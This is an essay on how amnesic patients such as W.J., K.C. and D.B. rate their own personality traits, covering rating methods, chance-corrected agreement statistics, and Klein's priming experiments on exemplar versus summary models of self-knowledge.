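# Knowing one's own personality without remembering one's past: evidence from amnesic patients and language models

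## Memory, personality ratings and what counts as knowing one's traits

Some people with amnesia cannot recall a single event from their lives but can still describe their own personality. A psychologist asks such a patient whether "kind" describes him, and he says yes. When she asks for one occasion on which he did something kind, he cannot think of any, from last week or from fifty years ago. His daughter answers the same question about him and also says he is kind.

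Only a handful of patients come close to fitting this description, including those known in the research literature as W.J., K.C., D.B. and K.R. They provide a test of the natural assumption that people know their own character by remembering what they have done and drawing conclusions from it. If a patient without such memories can still describe his traits accurately, then people do not need to remember their past behaviour to judge their traits. But accuracy is hard to establish, because two people can agree about a man's character without either of them knowing much about it.

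### Memory for events and memory for facts

This research relies on the psychologist Endel Tulving's distinction between episodic and semantic memory. Episodic memory is memory of particular events as things one lived through at a time and place. Semantic memory is knowledge of facts and generalisations, held without recalling when or where one learned them. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, illustrate the difference with a pupil who hears in a geography lesson that Paris is the capital of France. For a while the pupil can recall the classroom and the teacher's voice, but later remembers only the fact.

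Tulving offered the split between episodic and semantic memory as a "pretheoretical" first step, according to *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum*, and many researchers now think the border is less strict than textbooks suggest. Knowledge of one's own traits is hard to classify as either. "I am stubborn" seems semantic because it is a general, undated fact, but it concerns only one person and isn't the kind of fact people learn at school. Researchers often classify it as personal semantic memory, though they disagree about whether that is a separate category.

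Amnesia comes in two forms, and many patients have both. Retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories from before an injury, and it often affects recent years more than remote ones. Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form lasting new memories after the injury. The most famous case is H.M., whose surgeons removed tissue from both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form new memories and lost some memories of his recent past, yet he performed about as well as healthy people on tests of factual knowledge. Arruda and Quian Quiroga mention that H.M. knew he had had a birthday party years before the operation, but not where it took place or who came.

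Retrograde amnesia removes the remembered evidence of what a person was like, while anterograde amnesia might stop him from finding out that he has changed.

H.M.'s surgeons had removed much of the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and which people need to form new memories of events and facts. Researchers disagree about how long old memories depend on this region. Some think the memories gradually become independent of the hippocampus. Others think a person always needs the hippocampus to recall an event in detail, and that only some factual knowledge of the event survives without it. Long-established general knowledge depends more on the outer cortex, especially the front part of the temporal lobe, which wastes away in semantic dementia.

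The other relevant region is the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the front of the brain. Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016), in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, review brain-imaging studies in which this region was more active when people judged their own traits than when they judged a public figure's. Several studies, though not all, found the same difference when the comparison was with a best friend or a mother. The region is active at rest and becomes less active when people start a task, so "more active" means that its activity drops less when the task is about themselves. Nobody has settled which mental operation this reflects. Scans of healthy people also cannot show that the region is necessary for trait judgment. Testing that requires studying patients with damage to it.

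### How researchers ask

Researchers can find out what people think they are like by asking them to describe themselves. In the Twenty Statements Test, a person answers the question "Who am I?" twenty times. The answers are rich but difficult to score, and researchers do not know why people mention one thing and leave out another, so most studies of patients use ratings instead.

Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002), in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, gave patient D.B. a typical version of the trait-rating test. They chose 60 trait adjectives of average familiarity, ranging from flattering to unflattering. For each one, D.B. circled "not at all", "somewhat", "quite a bit" or "definitely" to show how well it described him. He repeated the ratings a week later. His daughter rated him on the same sheets, and two healthy people of similar age and education completed the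 same procedure with their own adult children.

Other researchers use a Big Five questionnaire, which measures five broad dimensions: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. In *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* (2015), Allik, Borkenau and colleagues gave participants a form with 240 items, each rated on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The items measure 30 narrower traits, six for each dimension. Someone who knows the participant can fill in a parallel form.

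Rating one's traits is easier than describing oneself freely, because the researcher supplies the word and the patient only has to accept or reject it. Juskenaite and colleagues point out that people with advanced Alzheimer's disease can often complete a simplified rating task, while some people in this population say things like "I don't remember myself" when they try to describe themselves. So a patient can do well on an adjective list and still have very little to say about who they are.

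### Stable answers and correct answers

Ratings are reliable to the extent that a person gives the same answers twice. Researchers usually express this as a correlation between the two sets of ratings, which runs from 1 (the sets rise and fall together perfectly) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (one rises as the other falls). Healthy people do not reach 1 either; the two control participants in Klein and colleagues' study had a retest correlation of .74 after a week.

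High test-retest reliability is in one respect more informative in amnesic patients, because healthy people may remember last week's answers and repeat them. A patient with severe anterograde amnesia cannot do this, so something other than recollection of the test must keep his answers stable.

Stable answers can still be wrong, since a man who wrongly believes he is patient can say so every time he is asked. Klein and Gangi, in *The multiplicity of self*, describe a real example in K.R., a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease. Her self-ratings on two occasions correlated at .86, but they correlated at only .31 with her daughter's ratings of her and at −.11 with her caregiver's.

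Judging the accuracy of a self-rating requires an outside standard, but there is no direct measure of how kind somebody is. Researchers usually check instead whether the person's ratings agree with those of an informant, a relative, friend or carer who rates the person on the same words. Allik and colleagues argue that agreement is necessary for accuracy because two judges who disagree about a trait cannot both be right. Agreement is not sufficient, however, because both judges may make the same mistake. A patient and his daughter may do so, perhaps because they have told each other the same family stories for decades. The daughter may also be describing the father she grew up with rather than the man he became after his illness, so it matters which period the researcher asks her to rate.

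Informants also differ in how much they can see. *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* summarises earlier work showing that raters agree better about visible traits that carry little judgment of worth, such as extraversion. In Allik and colleagues' samples, self-ratings and informants' ratings correlated at .56 for assertiveness and at .32 for openness to values. *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality* reports that the usual range for most traits is .30 to .55. Healthy couples' ratings do not match perfectly, so there is no reason to expect a perfect match between a patient's ratings and his wife's.

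A poor match may therefore be the informant's fault. Klein and Gangi report a sensible check on this in K.R.'s case. Her daughter and her caregiver also rated other people, and those ratings correlated strongly with other judges' ratings, so the two were not bad judges of character in general.

### Agreement that needs no knowledge

Some studies report agreement as the percentage of words on which two raters gave the same answer. This figure can be misleading because it includes agreement by chance. Suppose that a patient and his mother each endorse 70% of the words on a list, choosing them at random. Both say yes to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the words, and both say no to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they agree on 58% of the list without using any knowledge of the patient's traits.

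Now suppose they actually agree on 75%. The standard correction, Cohen's kappa, takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

(0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.40

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so three-quarters agreement has shrunk to something fairly modest.

How much it shrinks depends on what one assumes about guessing. Cohen's method uses a baseline in which both raters guess on every word. Westover, Westover and Westover (2024) explain in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* that critics consider this baseline unrealistic and too harsh. They use a different model, in which raters know the answer to easy items and toss a coin on hard ones. Two people tossing coins disagree half the time, so disagreement on 25% of the words implies that the raters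 guessed on 50% of them and agreed by luck on half of those, or 25% of all the words. Under this model, the same data give (0.75 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.67.

For trait words the lower figure is probably the safer one, since a man who has no idea whether he is generous will probably say yes rather than guess at random. But kappa can be low even when agreement is high if one answer is very common, a problem examined in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. If two raters each endorse 90% of the words and agree on 85%, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.17. Yet they may have agreed because most of the words really did apply. An agreement percentage is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how many words each rater endorsed.

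Neither correction addresses a worse problem, which is that people endorse the words that flatter them. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, participants rated themselves 5.89 on average for "competent" and 1.63 for "unintelligent", but rated the average person 4.49 and 3.34. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect, and Juskenaite and colleagues describe it as normal in mentally healthy people.

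Given a list of 70 flattering words and 30 unflattering ones, a patient could accept all 70 and reject all 30, and his loving mother could rate him the same way. They would agree on every word without using any information about him. Kappa would be 1, because it allows for how many words each rater endorsed but not for which ones. His retest reliability would also be perfect if he answered the same way again.

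Klein and colleagues dealt with this by also comparing D.B.'s self-ratings with ratings of other people. His self-ratings correlated at .64 with his daughter's ratings of him, and at an average of .30 with the ratings that the control participants' children gave their own parents, who had no connection to D.B. If he and his daughter had only been choosing favorable words, these correlations should have been about equal. The .30 roughly reflects flattery plus whatever D.B. has in common with other parents of his age, and the gap between .30 and .64 reflects what is particular to him. The estimate is rough because there were only two control families.

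They also examined his answers word by word. D.B. had accepted 14 words for undesirable traits, including "prejudiced" and "ungrateful", which he would not have done if he were only trying to look good.

### What a correlation across traits can and cannot show

Personality researchers usually correlate ratings across people. For example, they test whether people who rate themselves high on assertiveness are also rated high by informants. This is impossible with a single patient, so the researcher instead correlates the patient's 60 ratings of himself with his daughter's 60 ratings of him. Psychologists call this profile agreement. A high correlation means that the two put his traits in a similar order, for example by both rating him more outgoing than tidy and more tidy than anxious. The method works for single cases because the sample consists of traits instead of participants. However,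 the 60 ratings are not independent, since someone who accepts "kind" will usually accept "friendly" and "warm" as well.

Profile agreement ignores the overall level of the ratings. If the daughter rates her father one step lower than he rates himself on every word, the correlation is still a perfect 1. Nor does it show whether he is more stubborn than other men, only whether stubbornness ranks high among his own traits. It can also be misleadingly low when someone's traits are all about equally strong. His ratings then vary so little that he and his daughter could give almost the same ratings and still have a correlation near zero.

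The bigger difficulty is that a rater can do well on profile agreement by describing a typical person, as *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* explains. This works because people resemble one another; most, for example, are more kind than cruel. Typical profiles are also flattering, and Wood and Furr (2015), in *The Correlates of Similarity Estimates are Often Misleadingly Positive*, call the combined problem the normative-desirability confound.

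Allik and colleagues compared self-ratings with informant ratings in 4,115 pairs and found an average profile correlation of .57. The correlation fell to .41 when they rescored every trait relative to the average for comparable people, so that only departures from the typical profile counted. Ibrahim, Brill and colleagues (2023), in *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others*, found a steeper drop among 155 people rated by their mothers and friends, from .47 to .29 for mothers and from .41 to .23 for friends. Their questionnaire was about feeling like a fraud, so the exact sizes may not carry over to ordinary trait lists.

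This result complicates the evidence from amnesic patients. A patient who can't remember his own past may well still know what people are generally like, and that knowledge alone would give him a respectable profile correlation. He could even match healthy controls on the overall correlation while knowing less about his distinctive traits than they know about theirs. To rule this out, a researcher needs the average profile for the same list of words, or at least a comparison with other families like the one Klein and colleagues made.

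## Patient W.J. and the dispute between stored summaries and remembered examples

A patient's ratings can show that he knows his own traits without showing how he arrives at his answers. Psychologists have mainly argued over two possibilities, which Klein and colleagues call the computational view and the abstraction view. The names "exemplar model" and "summary model" are plainer because they describe what a person consults to answer.

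According to the exemplar model, each time a woman wonders whether she is kind, she recalls past behaviour relevant to kindness and judges how well it fits the trait. According to the summary model, she looks up a generalisation she formed long ago, such as "usually kind". She based it on her behaviour, but she can use it without remembering any of that behaviour.

In both models, self-knowledge comes from what a person has done, but only the exemplar model requires her to remember it when she judges her traits. Amnesia should therefore provide a test between them. Someone who cannot recall her behaviour would have no basis for judging her traits if the exemplar model is right, but could judge them as well as before if the summary model is right and the injury spared her generalisations.

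### How a summary can outlast the events behind it

It may seem odd that a generalisation could survive when all the evidence for it has gone. A running average shows how this is possible. The formula below is only an illustration, and Klein and his co-workers did not propose it:

S_n = S_(n-1) + (x_n − S_(n-1))/n

Here S_n is the share of a man's acts that were friendly after n acts, and x_n is 1 if the latest act was friendly and 0 if it was not. If 16 of his first 20 acts were friendly, S is 0.80. If his next act is unfriendly, S falls to 0.80 + (0 − 0.80)/21, or about 0.76. This calculation uses only the old average, the number of acts and the latest act, so he could have forgotten all 20 earlier acts.

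After ten unfriendly acts, S is 16/30, or 0.53. But if an injury has stopped the man from updating the average, it is still 0.80, and he will go on calling himself friendly. Both versions of the man can describe his traits without remembering his past, but only the one who can still update the average has noticed that he has changed.

How people update their summaries is less clear. In 2002 Klein and his co-workers thought it undecided whether people revise a summary as each event happens or work it out later from stored memories. By 2013, in *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge*, Klein had come to favour revision as events happen, citing experiments in which people learned about a stranger's behaviour from a computer screen. He still conceded that no available method could rule out some role for unconscious memories in forming the summaries.

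### The priming experiments

In healthy people, an accurate summary of someone's behaviour and a representative sample of it lead to the same answer, so researchers cannot settle the dispute by comparing answers. Stanley Klein and Judith Loftus, psychologists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, instead measured how long people took to answer.

Their method relied on priming, in which doing one task makes related information quicker to recall in the next. If a woman decides whether she is kind by retrieving kind acts, she should then be quicker to recall one. Klein points out that recalling a kind act should also speed up a later judgment about kindness. The summary model predicts neither effect.

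The experiment used three tasks. In the describe task, the participant decided whether a word such as "kind" described her. In the recall task, she remembered a specific incident in which she had behaved kindly. In the define task, she thought about what "kind" means, which made her process the word without judging anybody. She did two tasks in a row, and a computer timed the second. The key question is whether she recalled an incident faster after describing herself than after defining the word.

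The exemplar model predicts priming: people should recall an incident matching a trait faster after judging whether the trait describes them than after defining the word. Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2001), in *Priming Exceptions*, tested 18 undergraduates on 96 trait words and did not find this effect. The students took an average of 6.3 seconds to recall a matching incident after judging themselves and 6.0 seconds after defining the word. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the prediction. According to Klein, more than a dozen studies gave the same result, except in certain situations where the summary model also predicted priming.

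The researchers tested whether people have summaries only for the traits they care about. Someone who prides herself on her kindness, for example, might have a summary of how kind she is but need to search her memory to judge whether she is punctual. Participants rated how well each word described them, and the researchers sorted the response times by these ratings. Judging a trait did not speed up the task that followed, whether the word described the participant well, moderately or badly. They suggested that people have so much experience of themselves that they have formed a summary for almost every trait.

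A weakness of this argument is that it rests on the absence of an effect. Healthy people have both summaries and memories available, so they may have retrieved memories while judging themselves, and the method may have been too insensitive to detect it. Klein and colleagues credit this objection to the psychologist J. M. Keenan. The define task might also be a poor control, because a person who thinks about the meaning of "kind" may well remember something kind she did. Both tasks would then speed up later recall equally.

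A follow-up in *Priming Exceptions* deals fairly well with the worry about the define task. Klein and his co-workers dropped that task without replacing it, and participants still took 6.4 seconds to recall a matching incident whether or not they had just judged themselves.

The best reply to the charge that the method is insensitive comes from an experiment in which another 18 students judged their mothers. For traits that described their mothers moderately well, the students took 8.5 seconds to recall a matching incident after defining the word, but only 6.2 seconds after judging her. So the method can detect when people retrieve memories. According to the researchers, the students had seen too few relevant occasions to form a summary of these traits, and had to think of examples. For traits that described their mothers very well, judging her first sped up recall no more than defining the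 word did, just as when students judged themselves.

Even so, the exemplar model could still be right. In some versions of the model, a judgment draws slightly on hundreds of memories at once, which might not make any single memory noticeably easier to recall afterwards. Klein and colleagues accept that data from people with normal memory can never rule out every exemplar model or every summary model.

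### Why judging a trait brings exceptions to mind

If summaries are enough, it is puzzling that people keep memories of events at all. Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2002), in *Decisions and the Evolution of Memory*, suggest several uses for them. One is reinterpreting an old event in light of new information. For example, Fred's help with your household repairs looks friendly until you learn that he is attracted to your wife. A running average could not be corrected for this, because it does not record which acts went into it.

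They also argue that without the original memories it is hard to know how far a new act should change a judgment. An unfriendly act by Fred should count for less after 30 earlier occasions than after three. But the memories may not be strictly necessary, because a running average can be updated using only a count of the earlier occasions. One unfriendly act lowers a perfect average of 1 to 0.75 after three friendly acts, and to 0.97 after 30.

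Klein and his co-workers tested their proposal that when people retrieve a summary of someone's personality, they also retrieve events that go against it, which show where the generalisation stops applying. They called this the scope hypothesis. Exceptions matter because a summary describes what somebody usually does, but people make decisions about particular situations. Knowing that a friend is usually calm does not help a host much if the other guests will want to argue about abortion, the one subject on which she loses her temper. The hypothesis makes the strange prediction that asking someone whether she is kind will make her quicker to recall a time when she was unkind.

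*Priming Exceptions* reports the test. On half the trials, the second word was the opposite of the first, so a participant might judge whether she was polite and then recall an occasion when she was rude. The table gives the average recall times in seconds.

| Whom the participants judged | Incident recalled | After defining the word | After judging the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves, all traits | Matching the trait | 6.0 | 6.3 |
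| Themselves, all traits | Opposite to the trait | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Mother, traits that fitted her very well | Matching the trait | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Mother, traits that fitted her very well | Opposite to the trait | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Mother, traits that fitted her moderately | Matching the trait | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| Mother, traits that fitted her moderately | Opposite to the trait | 7.3 | 8.2 |

Judging themselves made the students about a second and a half faster at recalling an opposite incident. This also bears on the charge of insensitivity, because it shows that the method could detect the retrieval of memories about the self as well as about a mother. The results for mothers fit the hypothesis too. Where the students seemed to have a summary, judging speeded up the recall of exceptions and not of examples. Where they seemed to lack one, it speeded up examples and not exceptions. (The slower time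 in the last row was not a statistically significant difference.)

The pattern is neat, but it comes from small groups of students who did the tasks silently and pressed a key when they had finished. It is also awkward that the effect appeared for words that participants said did not describe them. A polite student who had just considered whether she was rude became faster at recalling a polite act, which is hardly an exception to "I am rarely rude". The researchers reply that the question was about rudeness, so the useful memories are of times when she was not rude. That is possible, but then "exception" means any event opposite to the word in the question, whether or not it is unusual for the person.

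The finding also qualifies the claim that people judge their traits independently of their memories, because retrieving a summary seems to bring some memories with it. If the scope hypothesis is correct, a person with amnesia should still know that she is usually calm but be unable to recall the occasions when she was not. A trait questionnaire would probably miss this loss because it measures only how well a word describes someone in general.

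### A student who lost her first term at college

Temporary memory loss offers a more direct test, because researchers can compare a person's ratings with and without the lost memories. *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) describes W.J., an 18-year-old student who fell and suffered a concussion in the first week of her second term at college. A brain scan showed nothing abnormal, but when Klein interviewed her five days after the accident, she could not recall any events from the previous six or seven months, which covered roughly her whole time at college. Her memory of the four years or so before the injury was also patchy.

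She still knew many facts about the missing months. She could list the classes she had taken and name her teachers and college friends, but could not remember sitting in any of the classes or doing anything with the friends. She also had moderate anterograde amnesia, which seemed limited to about the first 45 minutes after the fall.

The researchers checked that her problem was confined to personal events. W.J. could repeat back five digits, about as many as each of three healthy students. She recalled word lists normally, and she could name 11.3 items per minute from categories such as fruits and birds, compared with 11.9 for the students.

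An experimenter tested W.J.'s memory for events by reading out 24 ordinary words, such as "lonely", "car" and "run". After each word, she had a minute to describe and date a specific event from her life that it brought to mind. The healthy students drew 65% of their memories from the past year, while W.J. produced one from the past year and none from the past six months.

W.J. might simply have preferred older memories, so the experimenter read the same words again and told her to use only memories from the past six months. She could not produce any, while the healthy students produced one for 96% of the words. Four weeks later her memory had come back. She drew 83% of her memories from the past year, compared with 77% for the other students, and only two of hers from that year dated from the weeks since the first test.

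W.J. also rated herself on 80 trait words, using the same four answers that D.B. would later use. Five days after the accident she rated what she had been like since arriving at college and, after a short break, what she had been like in high school. Four weeks later, with her memory restored, she rated her college self again. Her boyfriend of three and a half years also rated what she had been like since arriving at college. Two other couples who had started college at the same time provided a comparison.

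Her two sets of college ratings correlated at .74, compared with .78 for the healthy women, who could remember college on both occasions. So W.J. described herself in much the same way when she could remember nothing about college as when she could remember it normally.

Her ratings also correlated at .65 with her boyfriend's ratings of her, the same as for the other couples. The researchers took this as evidence that she had not simply chosen flattering words, reasoning that flattery influences outside raters much less. A boyfriend may not be a detached rater, however. Her individual answers are better evidence, because she accepted 19 unflattering words, including "boring" and "undependable", and rejected 8 flattering ones, including "sociable" and "polite". But the study did not include a comparison with ratings of unrelated people, which Klein later made for D.B., and some of the .65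 must come from traits W.J. shared with other first-year students.

### Could she have used older memories?

W.J. still remembered her childhood and most of her adolescence. A defender of the exemplar model can therefore say that she judged her college self by remembering high school. People do not usually change much in six months, so these memories would have let her make a reasonable guess.

The high-school ratings tested whether W.J. had been guessing from high school. If she had, they should have predicted her later college ratings about as well as her first college ratings did. But they correlated with the later ratings at .53, compared with .74 for the first college ratings. Klein and colleagues concluded that she knew something about her college self that was not true of her high-school self, even though she could remember nothing from college.

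The comparison is clever, but the evidence is not strong. The difference between .53 and .74 was significant at the .05 level on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, but would not have been on the more usual two-tailed test. The test also treated the 80 words as independent observations, although trait ratings are not independent of one another.

W.J. could also have produced the same result by guessing how college had changed her. She knew she had gone to college and may have had ideas about how college changes people, so she could have started from her high-school self and adjusted it, for instance by making herself a little more independent. If she made the same adjustment both times, her two sets of college ratings would match each other better than they matched her high-school ratings. Her boyfriend's ratings could help test this explanation, because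 he had known her in high school too. If his ratings of her at college matched her college ratings better than her high-school ones, it would be harder to attribute the difference to her ideas about college.

Klein and colleagues accept that W.J. may have used memories from high school or earlier, or knowledge of what she was like before college. They add that trait words may have brought back some events that cues such as "car" did not. A word like "undependable" might remind someone of a missed appointment that she would not otherwise recall.

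W.J.'s recovery also complicates the case. Her memories of college came back, so the injury had not destroyed them, and they may have influenced her ratings even when she couldn't recall them. Klein answers this kind of suggestion with the earlier experiments on healthy people. Priming doesn't require awareness of a memory, so unconscious retrieval should also have sped up the next task, and it did not. The two kinds of evidence therefore partly support each other. The experiments were weak because healthy people could consciously consult their memories, which W.J. could not do, and the priming results give some reason to doubt that unconscious memories shaped her ratings. But nobody ran the priming test on W.J. herself.

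The objection about older memories is easier to answer with a patient who has none. Klein and his co-workers point to K.C., who could not recall any event from his life, yet whose ratings of his own traits largely agreed with his mother's. His case is strong evidence against the idea that people must recall their behaviour to judge their traits. It doesn't show that they look up a stored summary instead, since a patient might imagine a situation and notice how he is inclined to act.

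## Patient K.C., who knew a personality he acquired after his injury

In October 1981 a 30-year-old Canadian named Kent Cochrane suffered severe brain damage in a motorcycle accident. Memory researchers, who called him K.C., studied him for nearly three decades. He could not recall any event from his life, before or after the accident. His personality had also changed, and when Endel Tulving asked him to rate his own traits, he seemed to describe his new personality.

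Unlike W.J., K.C. had no older memories to draw on, and he would have described himself incorrectly if he had relied on knowing what he was like before his injury.

### The accident and its effects on his memory

Gao, Keith and colleagues (2020) report in *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* that K.C. reached hospital unconscious and having seizures, and that surgeons removed a pool of blood pressing on the left side of his brain. He came round after three days and seemed to recognise his mother after about a week. In a rehabilitation hospital he read and talked quite well. How little he could now learn became clear only when he went home, six months after the accident.

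K.C. died in 2014. Researchers who examined his brain found that his right hippocampus was 91% smaller than the average for healthy people of his age, and his left 83% smaller. A few patches of hippocampal tissue had survived. He also had damage at the back of the brain on the left and in several parts of the frontal lobes, so his change of personality is hard to attribute to any one region. The abilities he kept are easier to interpret, because they probably don't depend on the tissue he had lost.

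Researchers tried many ways of prompting him to remember his past, including taking him to houses he had lived in and schools he had attended, and showing him family photographs. He could often name the people in the photographs, but he could not recall anything about the occasion. He also did no better than chance when he only had to recognise details of events from his own life, which suggests that his problem was more than difficulty recalling memories unaided.

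His factual knowledge from before the accident was much better. He knew the names of people he had worked with, could find his way around his old neighbourhood, and could still play chess and the piano. His intelligence was in the average range.

Learning anything new was extremely hard for him. Davidson, Drouin and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Social Glue*, list his scores on standard tests. In one test, a person studies 50 words and then picks each from a pair, so guessing gives about 25 correct answers. K.C. got 26, and 25 on the version with faces. He scored 36 out of 36 when copying a complicated drawing, but 4 when drawing it from memory straight afterwards and 0 after a delay.

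### From thrill-seeker to quiet man

Before the accident, K.C. spent late nights in bars, travelled to Mardi Gras with his fraternity brothers and took risks that probably caused several of his earlier injuries. Davidson and colleagues say that after the accident he was polite, cooperative and friendly, but rather reserved, and rarely started a conversation. They add that K.C., like the people around him, described his earlier personality as thrill-seeking and extroverted.

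Some of this change may be a direct result of his disabilities. The injury had slowed him down and made him less fluent, and his amnesia left him with less to talk about. But "quiet" would still describe him correctly, whatever the cause.

Two gambling experiments, published more than 20 years after the motorcycle accident, also suggest that K.C. was no longer a risk-taker. In one, a computer dealt up to five cards, one at a time, and K.C. could stop the deal at any point. He won if the winning card was in his hand, and the prize was larger if he held fewer cards. A risk-taker would stop with one or two. According to Gao and colleagues, K.C. preferred to wait for at least three. In another version, the computer started with five cards and took them away, so a merely impatient person would stop early with a full hand. K.C. showed no sign of impatience or of a taste for risk. He hadn't taken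 these tests before the accident, so they can't measure how much he had changed, but they fit what his family said about him.

### Tulving's test

In a study published in 1993, Tulving gave K.C. a list of trait adjectives, more than ten years after the accident, and asked him to rate how well they described him. K.C.'s answers in a second session agreed with his first answers 78% of the time. His mother rated him on the same adjectives, and her answers agreed with his 73% of the time.

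Klein and colleagues took these results as evidence that K.C. had detailed and accurate knowledge of his personality. They do not report how many adjectives were on the list, how many K.C. and his mother accepted, or which answers the two could choose from, so we cannot calculate how much of the agreement was due to chance. The table shows what Cohen's kappa would be if K.C. and his mother had answered only yes or no and had accepted the same share of the adjectives.

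| Share of words accepted | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa, K.C.'s two sessions | Kappa, K.C. and his mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.31 | 0.16 |

So 73% agreement could be fairly good or quite poor. It would be more impressive if K.C. had used a four-point scale, as W.J. did, and the 73% counted only exact matches. If both raters used the four answers equally often, they would match by chance on only 25% of the words, and kappa would be 0.64.

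K.C. agreed with his mother about his personality almost as often as he agreed with himself when asked again. This is encouraging, because his own answers varied, so they couldn't be expected to match hers much better than that. But the two could also have agreed because both chose flattering words, and Klein and colleagues don't report a comparison with ratings of unrelated people, which would test this.

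More importantly, Juskenaite and colleagues report that K.C.'s self-ratings were comparable to his mother's ratings of his personality after the accident but not to her ratings of his personality before it. Unfortunately, they give no figures for either comparison, and the case for updating rests on the difference between the two.

Flattery alone doesn't easily explain why he would match one set of ratings and not the other. It could if his mother found him more agreeable after the accident, since any flattering description would then fit the later K.C. better. But most people would consider "outgoing" more flattering than "reserved", which would favour the earlier K.C. His answers for a few words such as "quiet" and "adventurous" would be more informative than the overall percentage.

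K.C.'s mother also had to recall what he had been like more than a decade earlier, before an accident that changed both their lives, and she may have exaggerated the difference in his personality. That would have lowered the match between his self-ratings and her ratings of his past personality, but it wouldn't explain why his self-ratings matched her ratings of his present one.

### Why it matters that he described his present self

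If K.C. had described himself as a thrill-seeker who loved company, he could have been relying on a summary he formed before the accident, when his memory was normal. But he became quiet after the accident, when he could no longer form lasting memories of events, so he could not have learned that he was quiet by thinking back over the times he behaved that way.

This counts against the exemplar model, but it is also a problem for the simplest version of the summary model. If K.C. had behaved in an outgoing way 80% of the time for 30 years, and 20% of the time for the next ten, his average over his whole life would be

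(30 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.20) / 40 = 0.65

In this invented example, even a man who updated his average perfectly would consider himself fairly outgoing. To describe his present self, K.C. would have had to give more weight to recent behaviour or keep a separate summary for the years since the accident. If he really could describe his former personality as well as his present one, he may have had two summaries. But Davidson and colleagues mention this ability only in passing, and he may have been repeating what his family said about him.

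### Could he have learned it slowly?

Klein favours the explanation that K.C. formed a new summary gradually, as he went about his life. Each time he behaved quietly, he revised his idea of himself a little and then forgot the occasion. Klein points out that this fits Tulving's later theory of memory, in which information enters semantic memory when a person first processes it, without having to pass through episodic memory.

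To update his self-knowledge, K.C. would have needed a semantic memory that could take in new information. Klein says that K.C.'s semantic memory was "essentially uncompromised", and uses this to explain why he updated his self-knowledge while K.R., the woman with Alzheimer's disease, did not. This is roughly true of what K.C. had learned before his accident, although he did worse with famous names and vocabulary from the five years before it than with older ones. But Klein's description greatly overstates K.C.'s ability to learn new facts.

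In the interview that Davidson and colleagues report, K.C. scored 16 out of 21 for facts about his childhood but only 8 for facts about his recent life. D.A., another man with amnesia, scored 16 for recent life. K.C. also could not recall the floor plan of a library where he had worked for five years.

Gao and colleagues say that he could still learn a limited amount of new vocabulary and information about famous people, family and friends. He usually needed many repetitions of meaningful material, with as little interference as possible from other associations. Even then, he often could not apply what he had learned to new situations.

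K.C.'s personality meets some of these conditions. It was meaningful to him, and he was exposed to it daily for more than ten years. But there was a lot of interference, because he had spent 30 years learning that he was outgoing and now had to learn the opposite. He also had to use his knowledge fairly flexibly, by applying it to a list of adjectives. Slow learning is therefore possible, but his personality would be one of the more difficult things he managed to learn. Gao and colleagues count his trait self-knowledge among the facts he acquired after the accident, but they base this on Tulving's study, so it isn't independent support for the slow-learning explanation.

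### Could other people have told him?

K.C. may have learned about his new personality from his family. Juskenaite and colleagues note that people form ideas of themselves partly from what others tell them, directly or indirectly. If a boisterous son becomes quiet, his mother is likely to mention it, perhaps many times.

His social life makes this more plausible. Davidson and colleagues found that he had made no new close friends in the three decades since the accident, and that four of his five close relationships were with immediate family. By then he mostly saw his parents, his siblings and his parents' friends. He would have heard the same few people's opinions of him again and again, which would have helped him learn them because he needed repetition to learn.

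This explanation also relies on his limited ability to learn facts, since he would still have had to store what they told him. It differs mainly in where the information came from. If K.C. was repeating his mother's opinion of him, her agreement with his ratings is weak evidence that either of them was right. He might have known his personality only in the way he knew the names of people in his family photographs.

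A better test would use an informant who knew K.C. after the accident but rarely talked to his family, such as a colleague at the library. If K.C.'s ratings agreed with the colleague's even on traits that his mother rated differently, it would be hard to argue that he had simply learned her opinion.

### The dispute over memories he could not recall

K.C. may also have kept traces of experiences he could not consciously recall. He would then have remembered his quiet behaviour in some sense, and unknowingly used those memories to revise his view of himself.

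There is some support for this, because experiences did affect K.C. in ways he could not report. After he had seen a word, he responded to it differently the next time, in some experiments as much as a year later. He also learned computer-related terms from hints that researchers shortened a little on each attempt. But these effects were often narrow. Gao and colleagues report that how much a previous encounter with a word helped him depended on whether he had seen or heard it. A general conclusion such as "I am reserved" would require much more, because he would have to draw it from thousands of different occasions.

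Klein and Gangi had considered a version of this idea in 2010, after reviewers of their paper raised it. They replied in part that episodic memory means conscious recollection, so an unconscious episodic memory is a contradiction in terms. That reply settles only what to call such a memory, and they accepted that someone could reasonably ask whether unconscious records of behaviour affect trait judgments. They answered that question with the priming experiments.

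In a 2013 article on psychoanalysis and neuroscience, the neuroscientist Perrine Ruby argued that Klein and Gangi had overlooked the most likely explanation of K.C.'s updating. Even if he did not consult unconscious memories when he rated himself, he might have used them earlier to form the summary that he consulted. She asked how else one could explain the results.

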